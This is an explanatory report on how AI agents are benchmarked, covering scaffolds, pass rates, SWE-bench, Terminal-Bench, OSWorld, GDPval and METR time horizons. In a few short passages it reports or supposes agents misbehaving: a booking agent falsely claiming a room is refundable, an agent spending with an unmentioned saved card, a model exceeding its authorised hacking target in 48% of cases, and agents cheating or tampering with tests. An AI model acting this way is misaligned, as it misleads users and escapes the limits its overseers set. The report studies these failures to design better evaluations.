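# How agentic capability, planning and hallucination are measured in language models

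## The three goals and how language models are tested

Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. When developers release a new model, they publish its test scores and often claim that it can carry out tasks on its own, that it can plan over many steps, and that it makes fewer false statements. People in the field call these three areas agentic capability, planning and hallucination. Companies, universities and independent evaluators have built tests for each, and have had to rebuild many of them as models improved. Buyers use the scores to choose between models, and safety researchers use them to judge what a model could do without supervision.

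### From language model to agent

A language model takes in text and computes the probability that each possible token (a word or a piece of a word) comes next. To write an answer, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again, repeating until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, a very large set of numbers that developers adjust by training.

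The first stage, pretraining, uses an enormous body of existing text. For GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, this included publicly available internet material and information from outside partners, according to OpenAI's August 2026 update on the two models. The training program shows the model a passage, compares its prediction with the token that follows, and computes a penalty. The usual penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the true next token. This is 0 for p = 1, about 0.7 for p = 0.5, and about 4.6 for p = 0.01. The program then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the penalty. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, many facts and considerable programming skill, because all of these help it predict text. But pretraining favours likely sentences, which may be false.

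Later training relies heavily on reinforcement learning. Developers set the model problems, let it make many attempts, score each attempt, and adjust the parameters so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. The score may come from a program that checks a mathematical answer, or from a second model that predicts which answers people would prefer. Most current models write out reasoning before they answer, and this training shapes the reasoning too. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6 describes models that learn to "try different strategies, and recognize their mistakes". Users can often choose how much computation the model uses before it answers, through an effort setting with levels such as low, high and max.

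All of this still produces only text. A model becomes an agent when surrounding software, called the scaffold or harness, turns some of that text into actions and feeds the results back. Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a calendar program that gives wrong dates. The scaffold sends the model the request and a list of tools for running commands, reading files and changing files. The model first outputs a tool call, a line in a fixed format, to run the program's tests. The scaffold runs them and adds the result to the model's input: one test expected 29 February and got 1 March. Given this result, the model outputs a second call to read the file that handles dates, which has no rule for leap years. A third call adds the rule, and a fourth runs the tests again, which now pass. The fifth output contains only a message telling the user that the fault is fixed, and the loop stops because there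 is no tool call.

The scaffold matters more than this small case suggests. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. The limit for Claude Opus 5.5 is a million tokens, or about 1,500 A4 pages according to *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*, a profile by Artificial Analysis, which runs the same tests on many companies' models. An agent that works for hours can fill that space. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of its flagship model, describes two remedies in the company's coding scaffold, Codex. The older one compresses the work so far into a summary, which can omit why an earlier fix failed. The newer one lets the model keep notes and search the earlier text. The same model may therefore finish a long job in one scaffold and lose track of it in another, so an agent's score reflects both the model and the scaffold.

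### Benchmarks, graders and pass rates

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or questions with a rule for scoring the answers. The grader that applies the rule can be a program, a person or another model. A program might run the repaired calendar against tests that the agent never saw. OpenAI used a model, its older GPT-5.4, to grade answers on HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark, when it compared Astra with its rivals. Programs are consistent but check only what someone thought to write down. People and models can judge a report or a set of slides, but their judgements vary and are sometimes wrong.

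The simplest score is the pass rate, the share of attempts that the grader counts as successes. Many benchmarks also give partial credit, so the average score can differ widely from the pass rate. If an agent earns 100 points on one task and 40 on another, its average score is 70 and its pass rate is 50%. Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks, shows a similar gap. According to Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), the newsletter of a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex averaged 53.6 points out of 100 over 152 tasks but earned full marks on only 30.6% of them. OpenAI's comparison table for Astra lists GPT-5.6 Sol's average score as "53.6%", which a reader could mistake for the share of tasks completed.

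Scores also depend on how many attempts a model is allowed. On SRE-Bench, where a model must work out what a program does without seeing its source code, OpenAI reports that Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in a single attempt and 99.2% within four. The four-attempt figure matters to a user who can recognise a correct answer and discard the rest, while the single-attempt figure matters to one who has to act on the first answer.

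### What developers claimed in autumn 2026

On 22 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and a stronger version, Gemini 4 Carbon, on 28 October.

According to *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models, slashing API costs* (Franzen, 2026), OpenAI intends Sol for complex work that developers and office staff do repeatedly, and Luna for simpler, high-volume jobs such as summaries. OpenAI's evidence of Sol's agentic capability came mostly from tests of whole tasks, listed in *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* (2026). One of them, AutomationBench, consists of business workflows across 47 software tools. Sol scored 56.4% on Agents' Last Exam and 60.5% on OSWorld 2.0, where a model has to operate a desktop computer. To measure truthfulness, OpenAI used an internal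 test built from de-identified real conversations in which users had flagged mistakes. Sol made about half as many mistakes on this test as its predecessor. Such a test overrepresents questions that earlier models got wrong, so the improvement in everyday use could be smaller or larger.

In the *System Card* (2026) released with Opus 5.5, Anthropic claimed gains in coding, in agentic and computer-use tasks, and in "long-horizon professional work", which means work that takes many steps or many hours. The benchmarks Anthropic cited include Terminal-Bench 4.0 for agentic coding, GDPval-AA for office work in a range of occupations, and Humanity's Last Exam for academic reasoning (Franzen, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, 2026). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) also describes demonstrations. One early tester used the model to move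 680,000 lines of code to a new system in less than a day, and when Anthropic asked the model to cut the loading times of a web app's pages, it succeeded 39 times out of 40. Such demonstrations show what the work looked like, which a score cannot, but they are hand-picked and outsiders cannot rerun them.

METR (2026), an independent evaluator, had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days before its release and tested it on five tasks, mainly to judge how much the model might speed up AI research. METR drafted the published summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR signed off.

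Google made similar claims. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Koray Kavukcuoglu (2026), Google's chief AI architect, described Argon as a model for "real-world coding, enterprise knowledge work and cyber defense". In *Gemini 4 Carbon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) claimed state-of-the-art "long horizon capabilities" for Carbon and reported that teams inside the company had seen it run for days. A model can run for days without finishing its task, so the benchmarks are better evidence. Franzen (2026), in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*, reports that Carbon had the highest result in 15 of the 17 rows of Google's comparison. Outside testing found that Carbon improved substantially on Argon in coding and knowledge work but had a higher hallucination rate on a test of factual knowledge. Artificial Analysis still ranked Carbon first on its Intelligence Index at release, with 59 points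 to Argon's 50. Such an index combines many tests into one number, which can rise while factual reliability gets worse.

Of the three goals, planning has the least evidence behind developers' claims. In February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 "plans more carefully", as quoted in The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic introduces the Claude Opus 4.6 model* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*, a forum post from the summer of 2026, lists "long-horizon planning" among the new model's advances but cites no test of planning by itself. The closest test it cites is Terminal-Bench 2.1, which OpenAI describes as a test of command-line workflows "requiring planning, iteration, and tool coordination". A model can score higher on such a test by planning better, making fewer mistakes with its tools, or noticing its errors sooner, and the total score does not separate these causes.

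The term "hallucination" covers several different measurements. In OpenAI's table for Astra, the rate on an "internal hallucination benchmark" fell from 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 4.2%. According to the accompanying text, Astra is three times less likely to misdescribe its own capabilities. That is the same ratio, so the benchmark appears to measure what the model tells users about itself, not its knowledge of the world. GPT-6.1 Sol came out a week after GPT-6 Sol, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* has a separate heading for factuality beside those for coding and computer use. The factuality measure was the share of responses with at least one factual error, which fell from 11.4% to 7.7% at low effort, according to the newsletter *Last Week in AI #345* (2026). The 4.2% and 7.7% figures can't be used to compare the two models because they measure different things.

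When OpenAI introduced GPT-4 in March 2023, it led with a simulated bar exam, on which the model scored around the top tenth of test takers, and with multiple-choice questions from dozens of school and university subjects. By November 2025, the headline result in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* was on "tests of real-world software engineering". One reason for the change is that leading models now score near the maximum on some exams, which makes them hard to compare. In OpenAI's table for Astra, all six models score between 92.6% and 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The same six range from 19.1% to 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, so their differences are still clear there. Humanity's Last Exam also remains difficult, with a best score in the table of 65.0%, even with tools. Task benchmarks can quickly become easier for new models too. Later in September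 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* reported 70.6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 for a mid-priced model whose predecessor had scored 10.3%.

### One task, three ways to fail

Suppose a user in London asks an agent to book a trip to Lisbon. The user wants to arrive by noon on Friday and stay two nights, has £500 for flights and hotel together, and would like a short report on what the agent booked. Only one return flight arrives in time, and it costs £210. Two hotels have rooms, one at £320 and one at £260.

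An agent can use every website correctly and still plan badly. Suppose it books the £320 hotel first because the reviews are better, then books the flight, which brings the total to £530. Both bookings are valid and the agent reports the total correctly, but the trip is £30 over budget. The agent should have checked the price of the flight before booking a hotel.

In another run, the plan is sound but the action fails. The agent plans to book the £210 flight and the £260 hotel, for £470 in all. It books the flight but cannot get past the payment form on the hotel's site, and gives up after several tries. It truthfully reports that the user has a flight but no room.

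The agent might instead book both for £470 and then tell the user that the room can be cancelled free of charge, although the booking page showed a non-refundable rate. The plan was good and the bookings exist, but the user only learns that the claim was false when they try to cancel.

A grader that checks only the reservations and their total price will fail the first two runs without distinguishing between them, and will pass the third because it ignores the report. A grader that reads only the report would pass an agent that had booked nothing but described a perfect trip. Testers therefore measure the abilities separately. To test planning alone, they can put all the prices and timetables into the request and ask for an itinerary, with no websites to operate. To test reporting, they can compare each statement in the final message with the log of what the tools returned.

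Another version of the task tests all three abilities at once. The cheaper hotel sells out, so no combination costs less than £530. The agent should book nothing and explain why, but a grader that counts bookings would mark this as a failure. An agent under pressure to succeed might overspend or use a saved card that the user never mentioned. OpenAI used this pattern in an evaluation it built for Astra, with hacking exercises that were difficult or impossible to complete within the permitted limits. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its public version, went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases, and Astra did so in none.

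## What agentic capability means and how task completion is scored

Testers define agentic capability as success, without human help, at tasks that need several actions in an environment. An agent that picks the right flight and hotel but cannot get through the hotel's payment form has planned well, but it lacks agentic capability because it did not complete the task. The environment can be a software project, a desktop computer or a shop's order system, as long as the agent's actions change it and later actions depend on the effects of earlier ones. *Evaluating agents entirely on the Hub* (Rogge, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a container, an isolated software copy of a computer, holds a whole project and the model makes tens or hundreds of tool calls through the scaffold before grading begins.

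Because the score depends only on the outcome, the agent can use any method to reach it. This suits work that people do in many different ways, but a careless attempt that happens to succeed gets the same score as a careful one.

Agentic capability differs from knowledge. A model may be able to explain how to restore a database from a backup but fail to do it on a real server where the backup is in an unexpected folder. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the firm's overall index and had the second-best factual recall of any model, but did no better than GPT-6 Astra on the firm's Coding Agent Index.

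Autonomy is how much an operator allows a system to do. One company may require an agent to ask before every command, while another lets the same agent work overnight. The agent's capability is the same in both cases, but restrictions can lower its score. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%, according to R&D World (2026). Agentpedia reports that the safeguards activated on 20.9% of Fable's attempts, so they probably account for much of the gap.

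Speed is also separate from task completion. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks the model first of 74 for intelligence and 72nd of 73 for performance, a measure of speed, at about 44 minutes per task. OpenAI reports both score and time for OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. Astra reached 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. Speed affects the score only when a time limit cuts the agent off. To avoid this, Terminal-Bench 4.0 has a limit of eight hours per task, set after running the tasks with ample time and computing power. Leading models rarely reach that limit.

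### Why a score belongs to a model and its scaffold together

The public leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.1 includes six models that ran both in their developers' scaffolds and in Terminus 2, a scaffold from the benchmark's makers.

| Model | Developer's scaffold | Terminus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4% (Codex CLI) | 78.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.1% (Claude Code) | 80.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% (Claude Code) | 74.6% |
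| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.7% (Claude Code) | 66.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.7% (Gemini CLI) | 70.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.3% (Gemini CLI) | 74.4% |

Each figure has a margin of two to three points. The OpenAI and Anthropic models scored higher in their developers' scaffolds, but Gemini 3 Pro scored eight points lower in Google's. Gemini 3.1 Pro is ahead of 3 Pro in Gemini CLI and behind it in Terminus 2, though chance could explain gaps of that size.

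R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) gives two more scores for GPT-5.5 on the same benchmark, 88.0% reported by OpenAI and about 81% measured by Anthropic in a simple scaffold called mini-SWE-agent. Scores also differ on newer versions of the benchmark. Anthropic reported 70.6% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, but the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* lists 61.8%. Snorkel, a data company that supports the benchmark, also lists results for MBABench 2.0, where agents build financial models in spreadsheets. GPT-6 Astra passed 15.8% of the 101 tasks in Codex and 7.9% in ChatGPT.

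*OneDayAgent* (Zheng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the scaffold and the model each affect the score. It first ran one model, GLM-5.2, on 104 everyday tasks in four versions of a scaffold. The plainest version averaged 0.771 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding a step that splits the request into subtasks raised this to 0.804, and adding a final check and repair instead had the same effect. With both, the score was 0.821, but the average time per task nearly doubled, from 28 to 54 minutes, and the plain version still did better on 12 of the tasks. When other models were run in the full scaffold, the weakest scored 0.613. In this experiment, the gap between that model and GLM-5.2 was about four times the gain from adding both scaffold features.

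Testers can reasonably run every model in one scaffold, which isolates the model's contribution, although that scaffold may suit some models better than others. It is also reasonable to run each model in its developer's scaffold, which measures what a customer would use, but a gain may then come from better software around an unchanged model. Either way, the score is only useful if readers know the set-up. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, complains that developers often publish agentic scores with very little information about scaffold, prompts or tools. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scores 14.5% on Snorkel's Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaderboard, against 58.2% for Astra, yet Marie notes that the figures published in early September might lead readers to conclude that Muse Spark was the best model for agentic coding.

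### Repairing code: SWE-bench

SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix real faults in open-source software. Researchers at Princeton built the original set of 2,294 problems (Digital Applied, 2026). They searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults, for past changes that fixed a reported fault and also added or updated tests. For each change, they restored the project to its state just before the fix.

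The agent receives the project and the text of the fault report, but not the tests that came with the human fix. It reads the code, edits files and stops when it considers the fault repaired. The grader then applies the agent's changes to a clean copy of the project and runs two groups of tests. The first group failed before the human fix and passed after it, so these tests show whether the fault is gone. The second group passed both before and after, and shows whether the agent has broken anything else. The agent gets credit only if every test in both groups passes. If an agent repaired the leap-year fault in the calendar program but gave March 30 days, it would fail.

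The main strength of this design is that the project's own developers wrote the tests to protect working software. However, the project's maintainers might still reject code that passes them.

Most published scores come from SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that people checked for fairness. Claude Fable 5 reached 95.0% in June 2026, averaged over five runs, leaving about 25 problems unsolved per run. The independent tester Vals AI got the same figure. Mythos 5 scored 95.5%, so there is almost no room left on the subset to distinguish leading models.

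SWE-bench Pro, a successor from the data company Scale AI, has 1,865 problems that usually need larger changes. In R&D World's table, Fable 5 scored 80.0% on it and GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%. Newer tests of work on whole repositories are harder still. According to Snorkel AI, Claude Opus 5.5 had the best result on two of these in October 2026, with 16.6% on SWE-bench CLI, which covers changes across several files, and 39.3% on Senior SWE-bench.

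### Working at the command line: Terminal-Bench

Programmers and system administrators do much of their work by typing text commands, and an agent can do the same without having to interpret a screen. Terminal-Bench, a project of Stanford University and the Laude Institute, tests agents that work this way on a wider range of tasks than code repair. An agent may have to produce a working database, a formal proof, a musical score or a design for a mechanical part.

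Each Terminal-Bench task has a container with the necessary files, a written instruction, a human-written solution and a set of tests. The agent reads the instruction and runs commands until it finishes or runs out of time. The tests then check the final state of its work, whatever commands it used. Terminal-Bench reports that, since version 3.0, the software has copied the agent's output files into a separate container for grading, so the agent cannot tamper with the tests. Before a task is accepted, it is also tried with a leading agent, with the known solution, and with an agent told to cheat.

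The agent has internet access, because people doing such work would have it too. It is instructed not to look up solutions to the specific task, and the makers found this instruction "surprisingly effective".

Terminal-Bench 4.0, from August 2026, scores models by their pass rate over five attempts at each of 66 tasks. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard in October, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 64.8%, give or take 3.1 points, followed by Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 61.8%. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol tied at 58.2%, but the full run cost about $3,300 for Astra and $600 for Sol. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro first, but that model isn't on Snorkel AI's leaderboard.

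Scores from different versions of Terminal-Bench are not comparable. Astra scored 87.4% on version 2.1, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, and 29 points lower on version 4.0. Fable 5 scored 33.8% on version 3.0 and 44.5% on version 4.0, which gave agents more time and corrected some tasks. The developers now raise the first digit of the version number whenever a change to the tasks or resources requires rerunning the models.

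### Operating a computer by its screen: OSWorld

Many programs have no command-line version, so an office agent may need to use windows, menus and buttons. OSWorld tests this on a virtual machine (a complete computer simulated in software) running the Ubuntu operating system. The original benchmark has 369 tasks, or 361 without those that depend on Google Drive.

At the start of a task, the software opens the required files and programs. The model receives an instruction and an image of the screen, and outputs an action, such as clicking at a given position or typing some text. The scaffold carries out the action and returns a new image. When the agent stops, a small program written for that task inspects the machine. If the instruction was to add a column of totals to a spreadsheet, the program would open the saved file and check the totals, so an agent that entered the right totals but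 didn't save the file would fail.

When OSWorld came out in 2024, people completed 72.36% of its tasks and the best agent completed 12.24%, according to systems-analysis.ru. By June 2026, Fable 5 had reached 85.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected edition of the benchmark. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, interprets a near-perfect score as showing only that a model can do simple, realistic tasks with popular programs on Linux.

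OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026, has 108 much longer tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. They typically require moving information between several applications, and a simulated user can take part. The tasks average about 27 checkpoints each, according to Snorkel AI, and testers use these to calculate two scores. The binary score is the share of tasks in which every checkpoint passes. The partial score gives credit for each checkpoint passed, and some checkpoints count more than others. An agent that missed one of 27 equally weighted checkpoints would get 96% of the partial credit for that task and no binary credit.

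The choice of scoring rule makes a large difference. Steel.dev records that in a single run by Snorkel, GPT-5.6 Sol had a partial score of 62.72% and a binary score of 27.34%. The partial score better shows progress on tasks that no model can yet finish, but the binary score is more relevant to someone who wants finished work, because finding the one missed step may take as long as doing the job. OpenAI's 72.6% for Astra is almost certainly a partial score, since Steel.dev classifies the company's earlier figure for GPT-5.6 Sol that way. Claude Opus 5 had the best binary score on Snorkel's October list, at 44.33%.

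### Serving a customer under rules: tau-bench

In the tests described so far, the agent has its full instructions from the beginning, but a customer service agent has to find out what the customer wants and must sometimes refuse. Sierra, a company that builds such agents, released tau-bench in 2024 to test this. It has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline.

The agent gets a written policy and tools for reading and changing a database of orders or bookings. A second language model plays the customer, following a script that the agent cannot see. Suppose a customer with one of the cheapest tickets wants to move a flight to the next day, but the policy forbids changes to those tickets. The agent must ask for the booking number, look up the ticket type and refuse the change, even if the customer insists. If the policy allows a cancellation instead and the customer accepts, the agent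 should cancel the booking.

After the conversation, a program compares the database with the state it would have if the agent had handled the request correctly. For some tasks, it also checks that the agent's replies contained certain information, such as the amount of a refund. The comparison is exact and ignores politeness and style, so a rude agent that followed the policy would pass. The simulated customer words its requests differently each time, so an agent can pass a task once and fail it on the next attempt. In the original study, GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks, and its estimated chance of completing a shop task on all eight attempts was below 25%.

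A later version, tau²-bench, adds a telephone company whose customers must take some steps themselves, such as changing a setting on their phone. Claude Fable 5 scored highest on this part in Artificial Analysis' tests in June 2026, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

### Professional work that experts compare: GDPval

No program can reliably check a legal memo or a sales presentation. For GDPval, which OpenAI published in 2025, professionals in 44 occupations wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task comes with an instruction, often reference files, and a human expert's finished work.

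The model does a task that a human expert has also done. Other experts in the same occupation compare the two versions without knowing which is which, and judge whether the model's is better, worse or about as good. The usual score is the share of comparisons in which the model wins or ties. Fortune (2025) reported that GPT-5.2 scored 70.9% in December 2025, compared with 59.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, 53.3% for Gemini 3 Pro and 38.8% for GPT-5, which was four months old.

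Blind comparison by experts captures qualities that nobody could write into a test, which is the best reason to accept its cost. GPT-5.2's score of 70.9% is the share of comparisons it won or tied, not the share of a professional's job it could do. Because ties count in full, a model equal to the experts can score above 50%. If graders called a fifth of the pairs equal and split the rest evenly, the model would score 60%.

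Artificial Analysis uses the same kind of task in GDPval-AA, but a language model replaces the expert graders and compares the work of different AI models. The comparisons produce ratings like those of chess players. The software company Vellum reports 1,853 points for Claude Fable 5.1 and 1,824 for Claude Opus 5. On the usual chess scale, a 29-point lead means that the grader would prefer Fable's work in about 54% of comparisons. Vellum describes the gap as about 1.6%, but a percentage difference between ratings has little meaning.

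Fable 5.2 trailed Opus 5.5 on GDPval-AA despite a large gain on the Remote Labor Index, a test built from freelance projects (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). Comparing models with each other also cannot show whether any of them is good enough. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) instead used a fixed standard. It tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

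### One success in several attempts, or success every time

An agent may pass a task on Monday and fail it on Tuesday, because the software picks each token partly at random. Two measures describe this in opposite ways. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. Pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent has a probability p of completing a certain task on each attempt, then for that task

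pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

The score for a benchmark is the average over its tasks. With k = 1, both measures equal the ordinary pass rate.

Suppose model A solves the same half of a benchmark's tasks on every attempt, while model B has a 50% chance of solving any task on each attempt. Both have a pass rate of 50%. Pass^4, the chance that all four attempts at a task succeed, averages 50% for model A and is 0.5^4, or 6.25%, for model B. Pass@4, the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds, averages 50% for model A and is 93.75% for model B.

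A pass rate alone is a poor measure of reliability. Opus 5.5 scored 64.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Its pass^5, the share of tasks it would solve in all of five attempts, could be as high as 64.8% if it always solved the same tasks, or as low as 11% if it had an equal chance on each. Results for several attempts can narrow this range. Astra solved 88.0% of SRE-Bench in one attempt and 99.2% within four. With an 88% chance on every task, it would have reached 99.98% within four, so a few tasks must be much harder for it than the others.

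Testers do not know p, so they estimate both measures from a limited number of runs. The standard estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. If an agent succeeds in four of five runs of a task, there are ten possible pairs of runs. Six pairs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 60%. All ten contain at least one success, so the estimate of pass@2 is 100%.

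Pass@k suits users who can check answers easily. For example, a mathematician with a program that checks proofs can let an agent try 20 times and keep a proof that works.

Pass^k matters when an agent repeats the same job and each failure does harm, as with refunds or payroll. An agent that prepares a monthly payroll correctly 95% of the time has only a 54% chance of completing a year without a mistake.

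When a model is given many varied tasks and people will notice and redo the ones it fails, the ordinary pass rate tells them how many failures to expect. Even then, model A would be easier to manage than model B, because its users could learn which tasks it cannot do and give those to someone else, while users of model B would have to check everything.

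## Measuring capability by how long a task takes a person

A pass rate describes a model's performance only on the tasks it came from. GPT-6 Astra, for example, has very different scores on two versions of Terminal-Bench. METR instead expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task that METR estimates the model has a 50% chance of completing. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it. A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that would take a software engineer two hours.

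METR's chart of these horizons against release dates is one of the best-known pictures of AI progress. *Against the METR graph*, a critical article in Transformer, quotes the forecasters of the AI Futures Project calling the test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Many people who share the chart imply that AI may soon replace a large part of the office workforce. How far the chart supports such conclusions depends on how METR turns a set of tasks into a number of hours.

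### From timed people to a fitted curve

The version of the test that METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. A task might be to write a particular function, or a program that learns to sort data into classes, and a scoring program checks whether the result is right.

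METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR estimates the time a task takes a person. METR hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the models, and asks them to work as fast as they can. About four people typically attempt each task, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a reanalysis by Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley. METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which for two people is the square root of the product of their times. If one engineer needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long, while the ordinary average would be two and a half. The geometric mean gives less weight to one very slow person. If METR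 has no reliable human time for a task, it mostly relies on an expert's estimate.

Each model then attempts every task several times in a scaffold. METR's method page gives six runs per task, and a METR research note on the statistics gives eight as typical. Every run counts as a pass or a fail, after reviewers have checked suspicious runs for cheating. METR fits this curve to the results:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

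Here p(t) is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. When t equals the time horizon h, t/h is 1 and the chance is one half, whatever the value of b. The value of b determines how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. On a chart where each step to the right doubles the human time, p(t) is a logistic curve, which falls from left to right in the shape of a backwards S.

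The fitting program finds the values of h and b that best match the successes and failures. It uses the same kind of penalty as pretraining, −log p for each success and −log(1 − p) for each failure, which heavily penalizes confident wrong predictions. METR groups closely related tasks into about 80 families so that a large family does not dominate the fit. Each task's weight is 1 divided by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

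The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate p as h × (1/p − 1)^(1/b). For 80%, this is h × (1/4)^(1/b).

METR estimates the uncertainty by randomly resampling task families, tasks within each family and runs of each task, and refitting the curve to each sample. The 95% confidence interval is the range that contains 95% of the resulting horizons.

### GPT-5 as an example

In August 2025, METR estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, figures that tdo (2025) posted in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. These two points are enough to recover the whole curve. The horizon h is 137 minutes, and the curve has to pass through 80% at 25 minutes:

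0.8 = 1 / (1 + (25/137)^b)

(25/137)^b = 0.25

b = ln 0.25 / ln(25/137) ≈ 0.815

For a task that takes a person eight hours, or 480 minutes, (480/137)^0.815 is about 2.78, so the predicted chance of success is 1/(1 + 2.78), or about 26%.

| Time a person needs | Predicted success of GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 10 minutes | 89% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
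| 8 hours | 26% |

The chance of success falls gradually as tasks get longer. Each doubling of the task's length divides the odds of success by about 1.76, so GPT-5 had a real chance at a full day's task but would also fail about one ten-minute task in nine. For a job such as payroll, an employer would want the 99% horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds 99% of the time. On this curve, it is about half a minute. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

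The 50% success rate is an average over tasks of the same length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This pattern seems general. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if each run were an independent draw from the fitted curve, about 60% of sets of repeated runs would be all passes or all fails. The actual share across 26 models was 83%. Retrying a failed task therefore helps less than one would expect from a 50% success rate.

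### Common misreadings

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours. METR says it does not mean that a model can work alone for two hours, as many readers assume. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go and look up less.

METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task, because they could be divided among many people or many copies of a model. A typical task of several hours would be finding the faults in a complicated system where each repair exposes a new problem and the next step makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

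The people whose times are used also start without knowing the project, like a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who has maintained a program for years might finish a repair that METR rates at two hours in far less time. An eight-hour horizon is therefore not the same as an experienced employee's working day.

### Results from March 2025 to November 2026

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in March 2025 in the paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR's announcement of the same title (2025) reports that the time a person needs for a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it. METR's explanation is that agents more often struggle to string many actions together than lack the skill for any single step. The horizon doubled about every seven months across models released from 2019 to 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, had a horizon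 of just under an hour.

By the end of 2025 the best models could do most of the tasks, so in January 2026 METR enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* describes how it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also switched the software it uses to run the tasks, but this affected the results much less than the new tasks did.

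GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, although the model had not changed. Claude Opus 4.5's rose from 289 to 320 minutes, and that of an early version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. Most of the new estimates lay within the old confidence intervals, which were wide. For Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval had been 4.4 times the estimate, and the extra tasks reduced this to 2.3 times.

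Newer models soon reached the limit of what the expanded test could measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally, because the test has few very long tasks and the human times for them are often guesses. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and put its horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR also added a notice to the chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

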